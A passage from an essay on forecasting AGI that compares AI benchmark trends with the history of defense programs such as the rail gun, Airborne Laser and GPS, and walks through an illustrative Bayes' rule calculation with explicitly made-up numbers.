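Kannegieter also doubted "unhobbling," Aschenbrenner's term for releasing abilities a model already has. He thought tools and step-by-step reasoning would help little because a model could not choose the right tool or ask itself the right question. Aschenbrenner was closer to the truth on this point. Reasoning models accounted for much of the progress after 2024, and better memory features alone raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by more than 35 points.

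The critique therefore also shows the risk of basing skepticism on what models cannot yet do. Kannegieter relied on examples of things that models could not do in 2024, and models could do some of them less than two years later. His objections to the school-age scale and to unreliable work have held up better because they concern premise 4, the link between the measurements and the job. They give reasons to expect AGI later than Aschenbrenner's line suggests, but they do not show how much later.

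### Weapons that did well in tests

Defense programs can fail despite favorable measurements, as the Navy's rail gun did. According to Lin, a program officer at the Office of Naval Research called the technology a "revolutionary leap" in naval guns, and a former executive at the contractor BAE Systems thought it could "revolutionize naval warfare." The gun tested well, but it was limited by barrel wear, slow firing and the power available on ships, and it had to compete with hypersonic missiles and lasers for money.

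The Airborne Laser failed for a reason that had even less to do with laboratory performance. It was a megawatt-class chemical laser on a modified Boeing 747, intended to destroy ballistic missiles soon after launch. Sheila Widnall, who served as Secretary of the Air Force, thought it might rank with the atomic bomb and the microchip. The Pentagon mothballed it in December 2011. Defense Secretary Robert Gates had objected that a fleet of these aircraft would have to circle slowly inside enemy airspace, waiting for a missile launch. More laser power would have met his objection only if it had let the aircraft fire from much farther away.

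An earlier missile defense had gone further than either. In 1966 the Secretary of the Army told Congress that engineers had solved all the major problems of Nike-X, the successor to Nike Zeus. A later version, Safeguard, opened at one site in 1975, and the government closed it within months because of its cost and doubts about whether it could stop a large attack. Confidence in the engineering was evidently not enough to keep even a completed system in service.

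Forecasters can also make the opposite error and dismiss a technology too early. GPS began with clumsy receivers and reluctant users, and in the 1970s many people doubted that it was technically feasible. Lin attributes successes like this to years of experience, in which users find new purposes and engineers fix the faults. A forecaster who required impressive early results and an enthusiastic customer would have rejected GPS, one of the most useful military technologies of the century.

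Lin wants people to judge AI one application at a time, and his examples are mixed. The Air Force uses AI to predict failures in more than 3,000 aircraft and repair them earlier. In an experiment, an AI program trained to recognize missiles from images of a single missile seen at an angle had to find several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25 percent of the time, yet it reported 90 percent confidence in its wrong answers. The older model's failure is weak evidence about current models, but it is another case in which a favorable number did not carry over to slightly different conditions.

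### An illustrative calculation

The skeptic and the advocate can combine the history with the measurements using Bayes' rule, which describes how much evidence should change a probability. The numbers here are made up to show the reasoning, not estimates of the chance of AGI.

Suppose that 10 percent of past programs that promised a transformation delivered it roughly on time. The skeptic uses that figure as the prior, the estimate made before looking at any measurements. The calculation then has three steps.

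1. Convert the prior to odds. A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11.
2. Estimate how much more often measured progress appears among successes than among failures. If 80 percent of the successes had it and 40 percent of the failures did, the ratio is 2.
3. Multiply the odds by the ratio and convert back. Here 0.11 × 2 is 0.22, and 0.22 / 1.22 is about 18 percent.

If 75 percent of the successes but only 15 percent of the failures had measured progress, the ratio would be 5 and the answer about 36 percent. As the table shows, the answer depends as much on the prior as on the ratio.

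| Chance before the evidence | After a ratio of 2 | After a ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 21% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% |
| 30% | 46% | 68% |

A ratio of 2 would suit evidence like the rail gun's test results. Programs seldom begin without an encouraging result, so many that fail will also have favorable numbers, especially for a single component. Such evidence still has some value, because some programs, such as SDI's lasers and particle beams, could not produce even that.

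A ratio of 5 requires evidence that failing programs seldom produce. The measure would have to test the whole system on something close to the ability people want and show regular gains over years. Outsiders would have to be able to repeat it, and forecasters would have to predict some results in advance. AI meets several of these conditions. METR's time-horizon measurements cover models from competing companies, anyone can test released models, and OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss in advance. The rail gun's tests produced no comparable evidence.

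The right ratio also depends on the claim. For a forecast that AI will complete longer software tasks next year, the evidence measures almost exactly the ability being forecast, and even 5 may be too low. For AGI within a few years, a ratio nearer 2 seems easier to defend. The trends are much better than the rail gun's, but they do not show what level of performance would count as AGI, and the field studies found that much of a gain measured in tests could be missing from the finished product. For the transformation of war, the ratio should be only a little above 1 until armed forces publish tests against opponents who can respond.

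Applying a ratio of 2 separately for each of five benchmarks would be a mistake, because the benchmarks share too many limitations to be independent. It would multiply the odds by 32 and raise a 10 percent chance to 78 percent. Five such results provide more evidence than one, but far less than five independent results would.

Measurement can also lower a forecast. With the same made-up figures, the chances of a program without measured progress would fall from 10 percent to between 3 and 4 percent. Anyone who raises their estimate because the horizon keeps doubling should therefore be ready to lower it if the doubling stops.

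Lin's cases can't give the correct ratio, because he chose them to illustrate a pattern. A researcher could get a better estimate by listing every major program that began in a given period, recording what each program's tests had shown after, say, five years, and then counting how many delivered. The researcher would also have to decide how to treat GPS, which succeeded but took much longer than a supporter in the 1970s might have hoped. Counting it as a success fits the claim that AGI will come eventually, but for a claim about 2027, a technology that arrives ten years late should count as a failure.

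The choice of reference class also affects the prior, and using past AI predictions instead of weapons as the class does not necessarily help the advocate. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier forecasts that had already failed. Aschenbrenner's preferred class, the people who said deep learning would never do something, would give a much higher prior. Each class contains relevant cases, so a careful forecaster would try several priors instead of picking the one that suits his conclusion.

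Good measurements can therefore raise a skeptic's estimate substantially without making the history irrelevant. To turn a 10 percent chance into an even one, measured progress would have to be nine times as common among successes as among failures. Dismissing the reference class completely would require evidence that no failed program could have produced. But a skeptic who stays at 10 percent after seeing the AI trends is implicitly assuming that the failures had equally good measurements. SDI's failures had no measurements that good, and neither did the RMA's forecasts for engines and armor.
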